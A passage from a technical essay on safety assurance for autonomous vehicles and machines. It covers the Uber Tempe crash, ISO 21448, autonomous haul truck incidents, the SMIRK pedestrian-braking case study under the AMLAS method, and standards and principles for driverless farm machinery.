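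Newer systems also make prediction errors. In May 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 270 vehicles after an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas in April. Nobody was injured. Zoox told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that the software could wrongly predict another car's movement. That explanation came from the company, not from an outside reconstruction like NTSB's.

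### ISO 21448 and harm without a malfunction

Conventional functional safety is poorly suited to the Tempe crash. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, ties hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions but the vehicle's intended function is inadequate.

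*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reproduces the standard's definition of safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by insufficiencies in the intended function or its implementation. The two main kinds of insufficiency are requirements that are incomplete because public roads are so varied, and limits in the technology, such as a sensor that gives noisy or partial information.

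Both kinds occurred in Tempe. The unstable classification was a technical limit. The missing goal for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk was an incomplete requirement, and the rule that discarded earlier positions arguably was too.

ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering condition" for a situation that exposes an insufficiency. According to Burton and McDermid's *Closing the gaps* (2023), developers are meant to look for triggering conditions, change the design or restrict where the vehicle may operate, and repeat the process. At the end they must argue that the remaining unknown conditions are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm.

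A developer might start with the scenario "a person pushes a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crossing". Tests on a closed track could show that the software's classification of the person changes every half second and that the predicted path points the wrong way. The developer could change the software to keep the earlier positions, limit the car's speed, or exclude such roads from the operational design domain until the software can handle them. The developer would then test variations, such as two people with one bicycle or someone pushing a shopping trolley.

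Pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk were a known triggering condition for Uber, since the company trained its drivers for them. The standard would have given assessors a reason to ask how the software handled such pedestrians. It was less obvious that the software lost an object's past positions when the object's class changed, and an assessor could have found this only by testing or by reading the design closely.

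The method's weak point is deciding when to stop looking for triggering conditions. According to Burton and McDermid, ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for the risk from unknown ones. They expect some unknown conditions to remain in any complex automated system, and those that involve several circumstances at once are difficult or impossible to predict. A manufacturer can follow the whole process and still have no figure comparable to the dangerous failure rate for a performance level.

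### Whether machinery has an equivalent

Machinery appears to have no direct counterpart to ISO 21448. When Ding and colleagues reviewed the standards relevant to their humanoid robot in 2026, they listed standards for control systems, emergency stops, protective equipment, industrial robots and driverless trucks. None of these is a general standard for functions that work as designed but are inadequate. Such a standard would have been relevant to their robot, so its absence from the list suggests that none exists, although a list made for one robot can't prove this.

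The closest candidate for heavy machines is a standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining equipment. According to BSI's *Earth-moving machinery and mining*, the standard sets safety requirements for the machines, their hardware and software, and the surrounding systems and infrastructure. It covers the whole site, which makes it broader than ISO 21448, but it is not a dedicated method for finding and reducing insufficiencies in perception or prediction.

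*Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (2024) cites ISO 21448 alongside ISO 12100 and ISO 13849. A manufacturer could use the method in ISO 21448, for example by searching for the postures and clothing that cause the loader's detector to miss people. But ISO 21448 is written for road vehicles, so following it would not give the loader a presumption of conformity with machinery law.

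Manufacturers must still deal with such hazards, but they have no agreed method for showing that a learned function is good enough. KAN, a German organisation that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, notes in *Safe machines* (2021) that a control system may learn behaviour that is inconsistent with its developers' goal. It adds that even a system that stops learning before it goes into use can be hard to assess and verify.

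KAN sees no implications for machine safety if the design reliably prevents learned decisions from affecting safety. The loader that keeps its scanner for stopping is an example of such a design. However, KANBrief (2025) reports that machines are appearing on the market labelled as compliant before they are fully developed, so technical measures do not yet guarantee their safety in every respect.

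### A driverless haul truck and a water cart

A driverless machine can cause an accident even when learning plays no evident part, as in a collision at an open-pit mine in Western Australia. The state's regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes the collision in *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*.

Autonomous trucks were carrying mine waste during a night shift. A control-room operator directed one to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop, so that it would end up under an excavator's bucket. A water cart with a driver was coming the other way. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted it or marked it on the ground. The driver did not know that the truck would turn, and tried to get out of the way after recognising its path, but the vehicles collided. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was significantly damaged.

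The truck did detect the water cart in its path. WorkSafe WA lists the truck's speed of about 40 km/h and its response time among the direct causes, because together they left it unable to prevent the collision. With the quarry loader's reaction time and braking, a vehicle needs about 34 m to stop from 40 km/h, while the loader needs just under 2.8 m from 10 km/h. A real haul truck may need a different distance, but the comparison shows that late detection helps little at 40 km/h.

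The other direct causes were the crossing paths and the unmarked intersection. The regulator also criticised the mine's procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The water cart's driver could follow the truck's path on a display, but was not fully aware of where the truck was going when the vehicles collided.

WorkSafe WA mentions neither machine learning nor a broken component. It says the truck followed the route it had received and reacted to an obstacle too late to stop. This is arguably an algorithmic failure at the decision stage, since the truck approached too fast to stop in time. But the more useful explanation is that the control system and the driver were using different maps of the mine.

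Burton and McDermid's term "systemic failure" fits the haul truck case better. It covers failures that arise from interactions among a system's components or between the system and its surroundings. Training the detector better would not have fixed the missing sign. The harm in Tempe also depended on people and procedures, but the software there misinterpreted what was in front of the car as well. The regulator reports no such error by the haul truck.

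Another incident in the same state did involve a breakdown. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes two autonomous trucks that stopped, as intended, when a communications trailer failed. Both trucks unexpectedly drove forward while workers were trying to board them for manual recovery. Stopping was the correct initial response to this run-time failure, but a stopped truck is safe to approach only if it cannot start again. The regulator recommends that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field.

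An autonomous truck collided with an excavator at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. The state's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after communications outages. Again, the lack of a defect does not show that an algorithm caused the collision.

### What single accidents show about frequency

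One well-investigated accident can prove that a type of failure is possible and show how it happens. After Tempe, no developer can reasonably claim that an unstable classification is harmless as long as the sensors detect the object. The crash does not show how often such failures occur, because calculating a rate requires a count of events and a measure of exposure, such as distance driven.

Even with both a death count and a distance, the fatal crash rate is very uncertain. Uber's cars had driven the 18 km Tempe loop about 50,000 times. If every trip was a complete loop, they drove about 900,000 km, with one death. Assuming that fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one death in about 36 million km to one in about 160,000 km, a 220-fold range.

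The calculation is also biased in a way that the interval does not account for. It uses the Tempe route, chosen because someone died there, and leaves out Uber's four other test locations. This selection makes the rate look higher than it would over all the company's tests.

Accident investigations are similarly selective. If the software had confused a pedestrian with a bicycle while she stood safely on the pavement, the NTSB would not have investigated. Investigations of serious accidents can therefore reveal a dangerous combination of errors without showing how common each error is.

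For machinery, records from whole sites are more useful than individual accidents because they can reveal patterns that a single collision cannot. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022), by researchers at Curtin University, compares driverless and manually driven haul trucks using 998 safety incidents at one Western Australian mine since 2013. Its results may not apply to a mine with different roads or more people on foot.

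A record without serious accidents can also mislead. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in autonomous mode during 37 other crashes and incidents. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two more, the test car hit a bollard or a parked car, and in the last two, a passer-by vandalised it. None involved a test car hitting a pedestrian, so Uber could not have foreseen from these incidents alone how its software would respond to Herzberg.

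## SMIRK: using data to say what a braking system should do

Uber could correct the rule that gave jaywalkers no goal because a programmer had written it. The loader's person detector has no such rule, because labelled images serve as part of its specification. SMIRK, a research system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians, is a good example to examine because its developers published the software, the data and the whole argument for its safety.

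### Why nobody can write a complete rule for "person"

An engineer writing a rule to recognise pedestrians might start with "an upright shape between 1 and 2 metres tall, with a head and two legs". This rule misses a crouching worker and counts a scarecrow as a pedestrian. The engineer would also have to express it in pixels, and the same person produces very different pixels at 10 m and at 60 m, or in sun and in shade. Fraunhofer's *Complex systems are a challenge for safety* (2021) describes the situations that a self-driving car may meet as too numerous to specify in full, let alone test.

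*An Analysis of ISO 26262* says perception may even be "inherently unspecifiable". It cites evidence that rules capture perceptual categories only partly and that examples have to supply the rest. It therefore accepts machine learning for perception, but suggests that a standard could still require conventional programming wherever a complete specification is possible.

Examples cover much less than a rule does. The quarry loader's scanner follows the rule "stop for any object within 4 m", which applies to every object, including those the engineer never thought of. A set of 40,000 photographs specifies what the network should do in 40,000 cases, and the training process determines what it does in all the others. For this reason, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) concludes that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. It also warns of overfitting,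 in which a network relies on incidental details of its training data. If everyone in the quarry photographs wore a helmet, the network might respond to helmets and miss a truck driver without one.

### The gap between intention and data

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for cases that lack the normal conditions for completely specifying a system's function. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the difference between what people implicitly intend and the explicit requirements that developers build and test against. The gap widens when a machine takes over decisions that relied on a person's judgement. For example, a loader driver stops for a man in a rain cape even though no instruction mentions capes.

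Written requirements can differ from what designers intend, and with a learned component, the data can also differ from the requirements. Suppose the loader's designers intend that it should never hurt anyone, and write "detect people within 4 m". They intend to protect a worker hidden behind a boulder except for one boot, but the requirement doesn't make clear whether the detector must respond to a boot. A reviewer could notice that by reading the requirement, but couldn't tell from it that the photographs in the data include nobody in a rain cape.

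Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, proposes writing down part of the intended behaviour as a contract:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here i is an input from the set I of all possible inputs, and M(i) is the system's output. A is a set of assumptions about the surroundings, and G is a set of guarantees about the output. For every input that meets the assumptions, the output must meet the guarantees. Writing "Detect a pedestrian in the road" in this form would mean specifying which features make something a pedestrian, at what distance the system must still detect one, how much of the pedestrian may be hidden, and how many errors in a row the system may make.

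Engineers can write the contract because they don't have to specify the correct output for every image. But it guarantees nothing where its assumptions fail. If it assumes that the person is upright, for example, a car can run over someone lying in the road without violating the contract.

Nobody can check every possible image, so Burton requires the system to meet its guarantees with at least a stated probability, rather than always, when the assumptions hold. The actual probability depends on how often each kind of situation occurs in use, which nobody knows exactly for a complex environment. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation.

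### The York method

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building an assurance case for a learned component. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method has six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Turn these into requirements that developers can measure on the component's outputs.
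3. Write requirements for the data, then collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Test it again, on data that had no influence on its development.
6. Install it in the complete system and test that.

Developers write a section of the argument at the end of each stage, and a failed test can send them back to an earlier one. The method covers only the learned component, so the level of risk allowed for the whole machine has to come from elsewhere.

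Adler and Klaes explain that an auditor can check every document an ordinary standard demands, but the reason those documents together show that the product is safe remains implicit. This causes trouble when the standard's underlying assumptions, for instance that safety functions are simple, no longer hold. An assurance case states the reasoning explicitly, so an assessor can challenge it.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes what the team believed was the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. The team came from the Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies, and the project took two years.

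### From a hazard to a set of images

SMIRK runs in a commercial driving simulator. A radar detects an object ahead and software calculates the time until a collision. If that is less than four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a pedestrian detector, a small version of YOLO with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers. If the detector finds a person and further checks show no sign of a mistake, the car brakes as hard as it can.

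Borg and colleagues deliberately chose an easy operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a straightforward country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Elaine Herzberg's case falls outside this domain in several ways, since she was pushing a bicycle across a city road at night.

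The team identified two hazards: the car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. The table traces the first hazard through the documents.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| Whole system | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Learned component | Identify pedestrians in all valid situations once a collision is less than 4 seconds away |
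| Measurable targets | Miss at most 7% within 50 m, and identify people whatever their appearance |
| Data requirement | Include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain |
| Images | Eight human figures, each in 616 simulated scenes |
| Test | Separate results for men, women and children |

At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 m in four seconds, which fits the 80 m range used in several other targets, including 93% accuracy within that range. The team took the 93% figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed in simulation that it was workable. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of injuries. ISO 13849-1 in effect does so when it links the severity of harm to a performance level. A reader can therefore trace the accuracy requirement from the hazard to the images, but cannot trace the 93% figure back to the hazard.

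AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and Borg and colleagues wrote 20 requirements under these headings. For relevance, every image must show a road from a vehicle's viewpoint. For completeness, the images must include people from 10 m to 100 m away, at every angle, and some who are partly hidden. The requirements for balance concern age and gender. For accuracy, the box marking a person must contain the whole body and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that could contain it.

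They then divided the figures among three sets of data.

| Set | Human figures | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casually dressed man, woman in business-casual clothes, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casually dressed woman, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Using different figures for development and testing makes the tests more demanding, because they use figures that were not in the detector's development data. But it also means that the network learned what a person looks like from three adults. The eight figures together include every type on the team's list, but the development data contain no child and nobody in work clothes. A whole collection can meet a requirement for complete and balanced data even if the part used to develop the network does not.

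### The check for unfamiliar images

SMIRK's check for out-of-distribution inputs is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. This one squeezes the picture into 1,024 numbers, a reduction of almost 97%. Since it has practised only on the development data, it should rebuild familiar images well and strange ones badly. The system compares each of the n values in the original, xᵢ, with its rebuilt version, x′ᵢ:

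e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

It rejects the image if e is above 0.004. If the values run from 0 to 1, this threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the range.

The team first fed the autoencoder whole images. This revealed large changes such as nightfall or fog, but the background obscured the difference between a person and a cone. They then used only the area the detector had marked, stretched to a standard shape. Even so, the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 m away.

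When the system rejects an object as anomalous, the car does not brake and leaves the situation to the driver. Borg and colleagues chose this response because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom the system misses, but can do almost nothing about ghost braking. The system keeps treating a rejected object as anomalous, whatever later images show. A driverless loader would need to brake after a rejection, since nobody is on board to do it.

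### Results by subgroup

Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on the verification data. The table gives the number of images in which the system missed the person. The percentages are shares of the images that contain a person, so some are slightly higher than the published ones.

| Group | Images with a person | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the autoencoder added |
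|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 4,255 (2.1%) | 7,017 (3.5%) |
| All within 50 m | 87,012 | 165 (0.2%) | 2,927 (3.4%) |
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Person at the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 (16.0%) | 226 (21.9%) |

Borg and colleagues paid most attention to the child. Nearly all the misses of the child occurred more than 80 m away, where a child covers only a few pixels and the targets no longer apply. Within 50 m, the complete system missed the child in less than 1% of images. The team concluded that SMIRK met its targets even for the most difficult group.

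The construction worker is arguably more troublesome. The detector found him almost every time, but the autoencoder rejected 2,546 of those correct detections, probably because, of the three figures, his clothes looked least like those in the development data. All of these rejections happened within 50 m. The figures all appeared in the same scenes, so about 29,000 of the images within that range should show the worker. On that estimate, the complete system missed him in almost 9% of them, above the 7% limit. The average for all three figures was comfortably below the limit, but it could be misleading for a quarry, where many people wear work clothes.

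The system uses the autoencoder to reduce false positives. Without it, the detector gave 330 false positives within 80 m, about twice what the targets allow. The autoencoder cut these to 23, but the system also lost 2,762 correct detections of people, or nine for each false positive removed. This problem was not apparent in the internal test, where the autoencoder added only 21 misses among 135,139 images of people.

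Another target is stricter in the written requirement than in the paper's table of results. The requirement is that in 99% of runs of five successive images, or half a second of video, the system must not miss a person more than once. That allows 1% of runs to fail, but the table uses a limit of 3%. The complete system failed in 2.3% of runs, so it passes under the table's limit but not under the requirement as written. The paper reports that SMIRK met every requirement, and readers could not have found either discrepancy if the team had published only that conclusion.

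The detector's average miss rate depends on how often people appear at the edge of the image. The camera's view is 45 degrees wide, so somebody at its edge is usually close to the car. The detector missed 165 people at the edge and 165 people within 50 m in total, so these are probably the same cases. Images with someone at the edge make up about 1% of the close images with a person. If they made up a tenth of close images on a real road, the same network would miss 1.6% of people within 50 m instead of 0.2%. Burton describes this difficulty with measured failure rates.

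Errors also differ in their consequences, but an accuracy figure counts them all equally. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph sign, which is safer for a car to misread as 30 than as 70.

Finally, the team tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, selected from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both runs counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking.

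The construction worker appeared in four of these encounters, and the car braked for him each time. That is reassuring, since a rejected image matters less once the car is already braking. But a system that fails to brake for him in 10% of encounters would still have a 66% chance of braking in all four.

### Who decides that a dataset is complete

The data requirement calls for every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain, so somebody has to list the types. Borg and colleagues took the list from the simulator's catalogue of objects, which contains men and women in three styles of clothing, boys in jeans, and male road workers, but no girls. The data are complete with respect to the catalogue, but this is little evidence that they cover the people who walk along country roads.

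Whether SMIRK's data is balanced also depends on what it is compared with. Children and young people up to 19 make up 23% of Sweden's population, 27% of the pedestrians injured or killed in the collisions that the team consulted, and 12% of those killed. One of the eight human figures in SMIRK's data is a child, which accounts for 12.5% of the data. The team could have defended any of the three comparisons, but they used the deaths as a guide and then added women to reduce a possible gender bias.

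AMLAS requires developers to justify their data requirements, typically through an expert review. The SMIRK team held a formal inspection in which reviewers from the participating organisations read the system requirements individually and then compared their findings. They added two requirements, that the detector should work whatever a person's size and whatever their appearance. The reviewers were not independent of the project, however. Software then checked the images for properties such as colour, distance and the position of people. Such a program would detect a batch of night-time pictures, but it would detect an absence of girls only if someone had programmed it to check for that.

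In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), four of the practitioners interviewed said they lacked guidelines for selecting training data. Others said that safety standards gave them little help, or that nobody had defined clearly enough where the system would operate.

### What label errors do

If labellers make the same mistake in the training and test images, the test cannot reveal it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people in the loader's test photographs wear rain capes, and the labellers marked all 10 as piles of sheeting. A network that learned the same mistake would miss all 10 and get a perfect score. A better network that found them would appear to have raised 10 false alarms.

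Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which three specialists labelled each picture. When the researchers replaced the majority vote with a label the specialists had agreed on after discussion, the model's measured errors fell by 30%. The model's design had not changed, so some of its apparently poor performance came from the labels.

SMIRK avoids most of this trouble because the simulator labels exactly which pixels belong to a person, but even with exact labels, test scores can mislead. The test divides the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area they cover, and counts the detection as correct if the result is at least 0.5. In one image, a sensible detection scored 0.3 and counted as a false positive, probably because a single stray pixel of the pedestrian made the true box much larger. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers struggled with the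 idea that a detected pedestrian could be a false positive, and they recommend training project teams to read such scores.

### What the simulator leaves out

A simulated scene contains only what a script puts there. SMIRK's images contain no signposts, dogs or bushes that resemble a person, so the detector hardly had to learn what doesn't count as a person. The team found that the detector needed pictures of cylinders to learn to tell people from simple shapes, but left open how developers should specify such negative examples in simulated data. The radar is also simplified, with all pedestrians returning one signal and all other shapes another.

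The team acknowledges these limits. They say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and that the biggest changes needed for a real system would be in how developers collect data and deploy the model. In earlier work, they found that very similar tests can give considerably different results in two simulators. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the records of who had contributed what, which the team accepts as a threat to the work's validity. They claim to have shown how to provide sufficient evidence for SMIRK within its narrow domain, though AMLAS still required 34 separate items of evidence and argument.

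The main reason to take the case seriously is that its figures are public, so an outsider can recalculate the worker's results or notice the changed limit. A manufacturer's technical file is normally confidential, so finding a similar slip in it would depend on an assessor.

### Writing down what can be written down

Some developers like data to carry the requirements implicitly because they then don't have to state the requirements themselves. Hawkins and colleagues object that this fails for rare events such as accidents, which the data may hardly contain. Developers still have to show that the system controls the risks of such events, and they need concrete requirements to do so.

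*An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests a workable compromise: developers relax the demand for a complete specification of the function, but specify the data in detail and check the data against that specification. For the loader, the data specification might require images of people standing, crouching and lying down, in work clothes and rain capes, at 2 m to 10 m, in low sun and in dust, with a minimum number of images for each combination. It would not define a person, but a reviewer who knows quarries could use it to ask why there are no images of someone climbing down from a cab.

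Written assumptions can also become rules for the site. Adler and Klaes describe an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. It works only if their clothing lets enough heat through, so the manufacturer can state this assumption in the assurance case and restrict what workers may wear. In the quarry, the operator could ban plain rain capes and hand out high-visibility ones of a kind that appears in the training images. This closes a known gap cheaply, but it protects only people who follow the rule, and a visiting truck driver may not have heard of it.

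An assessor now has to judge whether a list of conditions leaves out anything important and whether the photographs match the list, rather than whether 40,000 photographs are good enough. The specification can still be incomplete, but people with experience of accidents can help with the list. How many images or hours of operation each condition needs is a separate question.

### Assurance cases since 2025

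*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the stages of the York method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Its example is a vehicle that has to reach a goal, spend as little time as possible in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The reward and the training environment, rather than labelled images, express the developers' intention, and they can be as incomplete as a dataset. For example, if the reward penalises time in unsafe zones, the vehicle may still spend some time in them to arrive sooner unless the developers weight the penalty carefully.

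Other researchers want assurance cases that keep changing after the machine enters service. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) starts from an existing safety argument for the object detector in an automated parking system. It puts the argument into a form that lets software calculate the confidence in each claim and link it to evidence from the model and from operation. In SMIRK's case, such a link might have lowered the confidence in "finds people whatever their appearance" as soon as the worker's results came in. The calculation can include only claims that somebody has written into the argument.

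*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers driving systems in which one large model takes in images and language and produces the car's actions. It lists several methods derived from the York method, and attempts to use language models to draft assurance cases or look for weaknesses in them.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) calls the missing specification a "specification bottleneck". It proposes that large general-purpose models suggest requirements and test scenarios, which engineers then check using knowledge of the field, tests for logical consistency, measurements and human review. Testing, verification and run-time monitoring would all share the resulting "living" specification. Such a specification would very likely have kept SMIRK's developers from setting the limit for successive images at 1% in one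 document and 3% in another. A language model might also have suggested girls, wheelchair users and people in rain capes within seconds. The proposal is a research agenda with no worked example, and it leaves open how to resolve conflicts between requirements that come from regulations, experts and operating data.

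## Driverless farm machinery: detecting people in open fields

SMIRK's developers chose which people walked along their simulated road and put no bushes beside it. A driverless tractor or weeding robot, however, works among plants that can hide a person, on land that strangers can often enter without the farmer knowing. Its manufacturer has to show either that the machine will detect people or that nobody will be in its way. Mines rely heavily on controlling who comes near their machines, which is much harder in an open field.

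### KAN's four principles

Farmers and manufacturers in Germany have been asking the agricultural accident insurer, SVLFG, how to make driverless machines safe. The insurer did not want to answer alone, according to KAN's *Driverless*, an article on how the organisation reached its position. KAN therefore invited employers, employees, government and accident insurers to agree on a common view in February 2025. The result is KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025), a position paper dated June, with four principles for machines working on farmland:

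1. The definition of the machine's danger zones must be complete. It must take into account that the public can generally enter these zones, and that conditions change, for example when another machine drives into the area.
2. The machine must detect people "sufficiently reliably", considering all hazards. This applies to workers and to third parties, particularly children and people with impairments. Safety-related sensors must follow recognised good practice, and the safety level of current assistance systems is not sufficient.
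3. The same criteria apply to a tractor with an implement attached. The tractor's safety system must detect the implement reliably enough and, where necessary, include additional systems fitted to it.
4. Test dummies must represent adults and children in everyday clothing, in postures that include standing, lying and kneeling.

One example of an assistance system is a camera that warns the driver when someone is behind the tractor. EU machinery law does not count such optional aids as protective devices. A driverless tractor also has nobody on board to act on the warning.

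The third principle also puts technical measures before organisational ones. A tractor 2.5 m wide may pull a hoe 12 m wide, which extends almost 5 m beyond it on each side. If the sensors cover only the tractor's width, the hoe can hit someone the tractor would have missed. An organisational remedy would be to tell the farmer to check the sensors whenever he changes the implement. KAN wants the tractor to check the combination itself and stay put if it is unsafe. ISO 12100 ranks remedies similarly, with warnings and instructions last.

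KAN expects driverless machines to reduce workers' exposure to dust, heat, pesticides and vibration. It also reports that climbing on and off accounts for at least half of all accidents with manually operated farm machinery. That figure includes accidents of any severity, so it doesn't show that removing the driver would halve serious injuries.

The principles specify whom the machine must detect, but they do not define "sufficiently reliably", so a manufacturer cannot tell from them how often the machine may miss someone. KAN deliberately left technical details to manufacturers and standards committees so that they could follow good practice as it develops.

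### What ISO 18497 requires

In 2024, ISO replaced its earlier standard for highly automated farm machines with a four-part series. Part 1 (ISO, 2024) covers machine design, and the others cover obstacle protection, operating zones and verification. Farm machines vary so much that the series gives only general principles and leaves detailed requirements to future type-C standards. It excludes public roads and forestry, so it would not help the manufacturer of the tree harvester.

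The main duty concerning people is in Part 2. Its final draft, which ISO (2024) put to a vote that April, requires designers to prevent the machine from missing a person, detecting them late, misclassifying them or getting their location wrong. Read literally, this requires perfect detection, but the same draft says that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions. The clause imposing the duty gives no acceptable miss rate.

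The draft does list typical causes of failure, which a manufacturer can work through. Crops, dust or fog may hide a person. A thermal camera may not detect someone at the same temperature as the surroundings. A person's clothing may match the background. An inadequately trained model may be unable to interpret the scene.

Uneven ground is another cause on the list. For example, if a tractor's laser scanner scans horizontally 0.5 m above the ground, its beam passes over a person lying down even when the ground is level. If a bump tilts the front of the tractor up by 3 degrees, the beam is about 1 m high at a distance of 10 m and also passes over a kneeling child. A lower scanner would detect more people in a bare field, but among sugar beet it would mostly detect leaves. The draft also mentions this problem, in which the machine classifies grass or crops it could drive through as an impassable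 obstacle. The quarry loader's rule of stopping for any object fails in a standing crop because the tractor would stop for the crop, just as the loader would stop for the gravel pile.

Part 3 of ISO (2024) covers systems that keep a machine inside its autonomous operating zone, the area where it may work on its own. These systems must detect the boundary, monitor themselves and respond to faults. Part 3 does not cover the zone itself, including where it lies and what kind of barrier surrounds it.

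An annex to Part 3 lists the legal requirements that Part 3 helps a manufacturer meet. The list includes the reliability of control systems, but marks stopping, travelling and uncontrolled movements as "not covered". The annex refers to the outgoing Machinery Directive rather than the new Regulation. Even if Part 3 were cited in the Official Journal, it would give only a narrow presumption of conformity.

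Part 4 sets out how to verify these measures. ISO (2024) lists inspection, measurement, tests, simulation and analysis as methods, and requires manufacturers to evaluate the performance level of the safety functions. It describes test objects only in an informative annex, which is not binding. According to KAN's article, occupational safety representatives still consider the international documents on these machines unsatisfactory.

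### How mines control access

ISO 17757 is the comparable standard for mines and earth-moving sites. ISO confirmed the current edition (ISO, 2019) in 2024. The first edition (ISO, 2017) also uses autonomous operating zones, but adds an access control system, which is a physical barrier or an electronic system that monitors, authorises and controls people and equipment entering and leaving. The farm standard's zone rules keep the machine in but don't control who else may be there.

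Suppose a mechanic has to repair a driverless truck inside such a zone. She asks for permission at the gate, and the control system records her entry. The operator in the control room can stop every autonomous machine in the zone at once, and if the risk assessment calls for it, someone on the ground can do the same with a portable device. Once stopped, the machines can't restart until an operator intervenes. The truck also has to show when it is in "approach mode", in which it won't move unless someone on board acts. This matters because a truck could otherwise drive forward while workers are boarding it, as the two in Western Australia did.

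Because access control is easier to test than perception, it can do much of the same job. A switch on a gate can stop the machines when the gate opens. An engineer can calculate the switch's failure rate, open the gate a hundred times and check that the machines stop each time. The switch does not have to recognise a person, so it works even if the person opening the gate is wearing a rain cape.

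*An overview of current safety requirements for autonomous machines* (Tiusanen, Malm and Ronkainen, 2020) identified three safety concepts in the standards of the time. In the first, the machine carries all the necessary sensors and shares its workspace with people, but the sensors then available were suitable only indoors. The second, for outdoor sites with intensive traffic, separates the machines from people and controls access. In the third, for sites with little activity and enough time to react, a human operator monitors the machine and can take over. KAN's second principle in effect requires the first concept outdoors, where the available sensors were unsuitable according to the 2020 review.

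Even in a mine with access control, autonomous machines still need perception. Tiusanen and colleagues explain that people and manned vehicles may work inside the zone if the system monitors them. The water cart that collided with a haul truck was working among autonomous trucks. ISO 17757 therefore has a chapter on perception, covering missed and late detection, false detection, wrong location and misclassification.

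### Why separation fails on farmland

Fencing people out is less practical on a farm than in a quarry, which has one yard and uses it all year. A square field of 20 hectares has a perimeter of about 1.8 km, so a farmer with 30 such fields would need 54 km of fencing, plus switches on every gate. The machines may spend only a few days a year in each field. Where a public path crosses the land, the farmer may not be allowed to close it. A virtual boundary in the tractor's navigation system costs little, but it does not stop a child from walking into the field.

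A fence also doesn't protect anyone who is already in the field when the gate closes, such as someone asleep in the maize. The farmer would have to search the field before starting the tractor, and in a tall crop, spotting someone is as hard for a person as for a camera.

Separation works better where the land provides a boundary. Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, compare the Japanese test methods for tractors and rice transplanters, which plant seedlings in paddies surrounded by ridges. Tractors must pass a test of detecting people and obstacles. This test is optional for transplanters, which must instead pass a test that they do not drive over the ridge. An operator in or near the field still supervises both machines, so transplanters rely on human monitoring as well as the ridge.

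*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), which includes a survey of orchard safety systems, describes an autonomous tractor with a front laser scanner that could trigger a relay in the safety circuit, and with stereo cameras added. The tractor had blind spots below the forward sensors, at its sides and at its rear. Its developers did not arrange its several sensors as separate channels to raise the performance level. The survey also mentions infrastructure and procedures to keep people away while autonomous tractors were working. It warns that trees, posts, weeds or bins may partly hide a person who steps into a vehicle's path.

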